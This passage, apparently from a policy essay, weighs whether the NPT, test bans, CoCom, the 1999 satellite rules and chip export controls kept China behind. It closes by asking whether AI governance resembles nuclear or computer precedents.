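| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | End nuclear explosions | Disputed; the US Senate rejected the treaty | Open-ended | Not in test data | Powers with few tests |
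| American satellite rules, 1999 | Protect rocket and satellite know-how | Weak | Loss of American satellites and parts | Largely | American satellite makers; Chinese launch companies |
| Refusal of the Dutch lithography machine, from 2018 | Keep the best chip-making tools from China | American pressure on the Dutch | At least seven years | No | SMIC; ASML |
| American AI chip rules, 2022 | Limit military uses of advanced computing | Open: Sullivan wanted as large a lead as possible | Disputed | In part | Chinese developers; Nvidia |

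The intent behind these controls is a poor guide to their effects. Kennedy hoped the 1963 treaty would delay the Chinese bomb, but it did not. There is much weaker evidence that the 1996 test ban was meant to hold back China's weapons program, yet it left China with far fewer tests than the United States, and that gap will remain as long as no one resumes testing.

Delay seems to have depended more on whether China had another way to get what it wanted. Other countries sold trucks and computers, but only one company makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and nobody sells nuclear test records. Eleven cases this different can only suggest a pattern, and several entries under "delay" are judgements rather than measurements.

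### What the NPT did to the spread of the bomb

The NPT let China keep its nuclear weapons, so any delay it caused would be among the states it bars from acquiring them. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews thirteen quantitative studies of the treaty's effect on proliferation. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

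Countries choose whether to join the treaty, which makes all these studies hard to interpret. A government with no interest in nuclear weapons loses nothing by signing. Another may want the bomb, sign under pressure from an ally and find that inspectors make a secret programme too risky. The treaty changed only the second government's behaviour, but in a list of members both look like successes.

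Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared matched groups of members and otherwise similar non-members. Non-members had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in any year, and members had a 1.14 per cent chance. If those chances stayed constant, about half of non-members would start seeking a bomb within ten years, compared with about one in nine members.

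The effect is suspiciously large. Governments that want a bomb hide the fact, so two countries that match in the data may still differ in how much they want one. Fuhrmann and Lupu's checks suggest that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* offers simpler supporting evidence, noting that no country has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, and that only North Korea has withdrawn.

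Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman also conclude that the treaty substantially reduced proliferation, but their explanation is much closer to China's old complaint. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), they argue that the two superpowers colluded, like members of a cartel, to coerce states that would not comply. Coercion takes so many resources that the superpowers could sustain it only if most states complied voluntarily in return for a "grand bargain". Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on data about how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke it, and found support for the theory's predictions.

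On this account, the superpowers colluded because they had seen how a new nuclear power could disrupt an alliance. Maddux (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews by historians and political scientists, identifies the two disruptions as France's policies towards NATO and the Sino-Soviet conflict. China's quarrel with Moscow would thus have helped to create the arrangement that Beijing denounced in 1968 as a joint Soviet-American fraud, and that then reserved a place for China. One of the reviewers, Leopoldo Nuti, thinks Coe and Vaynman neglect the wider Cold War. His account still has the superpowers colluding, but it gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the rough equality of the two arsenals, which pushed both sides to stabilise Europe.

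Collusion could still benefit the states it restrained, whereas a cartel that charges high prices offers its customers no comparable benefit. Hal Brands, another reviewer, takes from Coe and Vaynman that states gave up the bomb more readily when they expected the great powers to stop their rivals from getting one.

Forecasts from before the treaty give a rough idea of what governments expected without it. In a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud cites a secret American study from February 1963 that named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. Four of them eventually did (China, India, Israel and South Africa), while Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never have. The forecasters had assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so, but Robichaud thinks most governments weighed the advantages and drawbacks and decided against building one.

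The NPT was one of several reasons countries gave up nuclear weapons programs. An essay published in Russian in 2026 by the Azerbaijani site Minval attributes South Korea's and Taiwan's decisions to American pressure, Sweden's and Switzerland's to cost, and Argentina's and Brazil's to the return of democracy. Robichaud compares the early NPT to a white picket fence, and says India's 1974 test provoked the export controls and pressure on allies that strengthened it.

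### CoCom and the Soviet computer

Michael Mastanduno, who wrote one of the standard histories of CoCom, reassesses whether it worked with Jennifer Lind in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025). They conclude that CoCom plainly failed if it was supposed to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal. If the aim was to keep a Western lead in military technology, the West did keep one, and the controls plausibly helped. How much they helped is harder to say, as the case of computers shows.

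The Soviet Union did not start far behind in computing. Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* lists it among the countries that had built working electronic computers by the early 1950s, when the United States led and Britain came second. By the time Washington blocked the sale of a $13 million computer to Moscow during the détente years, Western experts quoted by Time put Soviet computing three to ten years behind, depending on the field, and saw no sign that the gap was closing.

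Maurice Mountain, who ran export controls at the Defense Department, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The department later calculated that the lead in microelectronics had been ten to twelve years in the mid-1970s, and that Soviet theft and purchases had cut it to four to six by the mid-1980s. The estimates cover different things, but they differ enough to show that no one could measure the gap precisely, let alone establish its cause. The department was also arguing for tighter controls, so it had a reason to stress how much technology the Soviets were getting.

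A great deal of controlled technology still reached the Soviet Union. In 1963 the KGB set up a directorate to acquire Western technology, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its officers worldwide were doing this work. In 1982 the deputy director of the CIA said that about 75 per cent of the militarily important Western technology the Soviets had obtained had come through the intelligence services. CoCom's members also granted thousands of exceptions each year during détente. In the best-known breach, the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold milling machines that helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (Marks 2023) cites an estimate that regaining the ability to track the submarines could have cost the Pentagon up to $8 billion.

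Yet the Soviet Union made poor use of what it obtained. A study by the economist Philip Hanson describes a chemical plant where Soviet managers made the British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns counterclockwise. Installing an unfamiliar process put the managers' quotas at risk. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) adds that some officials feared computers could serve "antirevolutionary activity" and loosen the state's control of information, so few people got to use them.

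In *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a RAND study of Soviet technology policy, Gustafson (1981) argued that what counts in the long run is whether the buyer can absorb a technology, spread it beyond a few showcase sites and build on it. That still seems the right test. The Soviet Union mostly failed it, and Lind and Mastanduno treat that failure as perhaps the most important reason for its lag.

The embargo may have contributed to the domestic failures. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, a thesis on the 1960s, found that changes in Western controls led to corresponding changes in Soviet policy. The historian Chris Miller argues that copying Western chips kept Soviet engineers permanently behind, because each design was out of date by the time they had reproduced it. CoCom may have done some of its damage indirectly, by making chips harder to buy and copying more attractive, though Moscow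 also had its own reasons for copying.

For a Chinese reader, the Soviet case offers mixed support for the entrenchment claim. The leader stayed ahead for four decades, as the claim predicts, but the Soviet economy itself caused much of the gap.

### The satellites of 1999

Controls also hurt the countries that impose them. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, an American critique from the CoCom years, said that some 40 per cent of American industrial exports needed a licence and that Washington set far tighter limits than its allies. American businesses saw the effect when they returned to the Chinese market. At the Canton trade fair of April 1972, by Gong's account, some forty American businesspeople signed contracts worth $1.78 million, less than one per cent of all the deals made there.

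Satellites are the clearest later case. In the 1990s American companies made most of the world's commercial communications satellites, and some went into orbit on cheap Chinese rockets. When some launches failed, engineers from Loral and Hughes helped investigate, and the US government concluded that sensitive technical data had reached China. In 1999, as Marks recounts, the government moved satellites from the Commerce Department's control list back to the State Department's munitions list. Both companies later paid millions of dollars in fines.

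Under the American munitions rules, a European satellite with even one controlled American component needed an American licence before it could travel to a Chinese launch site, and Washington would not grant one. One European manufacturer responded by designing satellites without controlled American parts and launching them from China. Foreign customers with no interest in China might also prefer a European satellite, since buying an American one meant months of paperwork.

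Estimates of the damage differ widely. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, claimed in 2012 that the rules had cost American manufacturers $21 billion in satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009, or about $2 billion a year. The Commerce Department and the Air Force surveyed the space industry in 2007 and estimated much smaller losses, about $600 million a year in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006. Even that figure may be too high, because the surveyed companies judged for themselves which sales they had lost to the rules, and they wanted the rules changed.

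American companies' share of satellite exports fell steeply after the mid-1990s, but that doesn't settle whether export controls caused the decline. The market for telecoms satellites collapsed around 2001, and European manufacturers were improving anyway. Customers order only a couple of dozen large commercial satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts can change market shares substantially. Congress was convinced enough of the harm to pass a law, signed in 2013, that let the president move most commercial satellites back to the Commerce list but kept the ban on exports to China.

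The U.S. government's rule therefore did some harm to American manufacturers and helped their European competitors. China lost the business of launching American satellites and went on to build its own satellites, some of them for foreign customers. The rule was a poor way to protect the American satellite industry's lead, if that was one of Washington's goals, but it did achieve its stated aim of keeping engineers who understood rocket failures away from Chinese launch sites.

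### Chips and the lag in Chinese models

Chinese developers have said that the 2022 chip rules hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem but the ban on advanced chips was. The modest size of Chinese training runs also suggests that the rules hurt.

Domestic production could not fill the gap quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The American company xAI had already installed about that many in one data centre in Memphis. Kessler was defending the controls, and others thought Huawei could make more. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Huawei's main supplier, SMIC, has used older lithography machines to make chips at 7 and even 5 nanometres, while TSMC, the Taiwanese industry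 leader, was making them at 3. A far smaller share of SMIC's chips worked than of TSMC's.

The effect on finished models looks smaller. At the start of 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download a system that would have been near the frontier a year earlier.

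The gap in ability can change even when the lag in months stays the same. If the leaders start improving twice as fast, a follower who stays seven months behind ends up twice as far behind in ability. The lag in released models also doesn't measure how many people can use them. A country short of chips may train one excellent model but struggle to run it for millions of customers, and the shortage may limit use more than training.

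Leaks make the figures harder to interpret. Lind and Mastanduno cite a report that smugglers brought $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China after Trump returned to office. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, enough to repeat DeepSeek-V3's main training run about a hundred times in a year if they ran continuously at the speed of the chips DeepSeek used. In 2023, Chinese companies could also legally rent restricted chips from American cloud providers. American officials say that Chinese and Russian buyers can set up a shell company in days and that uncovering it may take years.

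Washington itself sometimes loosened the rules. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, and by August it was allowing sales again, reportedly in exchange for Chinese concessions on minerals. If it did make that trade, slowing the Chinese army was probably not its only aim.

### The comparison that nobody can make

Estimating the effect of the controls from a seven-month lag requires knowing how far behind Chinese developers would have been with free access to chips. If they would have drawn level, the controls delayed them by seven months. If they would have been seven months behind anyway, because American companies had more money and started earlier, the controls had no effect that this measure captures. They might even have overtaken the Americans, in which case the controls delayed them by more than seven months. The series starts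 after the first rules took effect, so it has no earlier period for comparison.

DeepSeek is the usual example, and it can support several accounts of what the controls did. Its engineers had to work with limited computing power and became very good at it, so the controls may have taught them something useful. But they trained DeepSeek-V3 on Nvidia chips that were made to comply with the first version of the rules and that Washington banned a year later. The model shows what a strong team could do while the controls still had gaps, so it can't be used to predict what the same team could do with only Chinese chips.

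US controls strengthened a policy of self-reliance that Beijing already had. China created a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, four years before the order against ZTE. Chinese officials and some American critics say that controls drive China to build its own industry, and Huawei's recovery after 2019 is a good example. To measure how much the controls added to the existing policy, researchers would have to compare parts that Washington restricted with similar parts that it did not, over the same years and with similar subsidies.

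The older cases have the same weakness. While CoCom still existed, a panel of the National Academies, the American scientific advisory bodies, decided that it could not yet assess recent changes in the controls because intelligence about their effects arrived too late. Lind and Mastanduno expect the current controls to weaken, as CoCom's did, and they think China is far better than the Soviet Union was at absorbing the technology it obtains. They point to solar panels and batteries, where Chinese companies absorbed foreign knowledge and came to dominate world markets. Both are good examples of absorption, but other countries did not try very hard to keep those technologies from China.

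### The case for the Chinese expectation and the case against it

The NPT offers the best support for the view that rules lock in the existing ranking of states. The cut-off date for qualifying as a nuclear-weapon state has not changed in more than half a century, and the treaty no longer expires. Disarmament has been slow. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other, by Robichaud's count. The world total has since fallen to about 12,000, and all five recognised powers are still armed. A developing country asked to accept a temporary limit on AI in return for later benefits could cite this record without being hostile to the United States.

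American conduct since 2022 has given Chinese officials further reason to doubt that a narrow limit would stay narrow. Washington described its chip rules as a high fence around a small yard, but Lind and Mastanduno record repeated expansions of the yard. Studies they cite found that the Biden administration widened the rules partly to impede China's efforts at self-reliance. In 2023 Blaine Luetkemeyer, a Republican on the House committee on China, said, "We've got to stop everything going to China." He spoke for himself, and a former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that he had fought every day to keep the yard small.

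But a latecomer can also gain more from a limit than it gives up. Most countries had no use for a bomb but a strong interest in their neighbours not getting one. The NPT and the nuclear-free zones let them show one another that they were not building one, and China benefits from Japan's and South Korea's restraint as much as anyone. Joining the NPT in 1992 also did not stop China from building the world's second-largest economy and enlarging its arsenal over the next three decades.

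Many of the other controls let restricted goods through, or collapsed when exporters wanted the business. A rule has to last to entrench a leader, and few of these did. In the table, China's greatest lasting disadvantage from a treaty is in nuclear test data, and China accepted that disadvantage by signing.

The two cases rest on different kinds of control, so neither refutes the other. Unequal status has lasted longest in treaties that most states joined willingly. Embargoes and export controls were most clearly meant to keep China behind, but they have been the least successful at it. Controls on lithography machines are the main exception so far.

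### Nuclear weapons or computers

AI shares most of the traits that made computers hard for CoCom to control. Nearly every industry wants it, and private companies make it and lose money when their governments forbid a sale. The Minval essay makes a similar point against the nuclear model.

The deeper difference between AI and nuclear weapons is demand. Robichaud's explanation of why only nine countries have the bomb depends on the fact that many other governments could have built one but chose not to. Few governments, if any, seem likely to give up advanced AI on the same terms. On this point, Su and Jia are right to prefer electricity and the internet as comparisons.

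The supply of AI hardware looks more like that of nuclear technology, because ASML has no competitor for its best chipmaking machines, whereas Japan, Britain and France could all sell China a computer in the 1970s. Robichaud thinks computing power is probably AI's nearest equivalent to enriched uranium, because the largest clusters are expensive and inspectors could find them. The comparison holds for training the next frontier model, but not for a model whose weights are already public.

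Computers are the closer precedent for AI as most people use it, while nuclear weapons are closer for a few very large training runs, if governments come to think those runs dangerous enough. Washington and its allies controlled computers to keep them from China and other countries, but under a treaty on frontier training, China could expect a privileged place like the one it has in the NPT. Such a treaty would also need China's cooperation, as the NPT needed Moscow's. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, warns that great-power rivalry is already weakening the cooperation that held the nuclear regime together.
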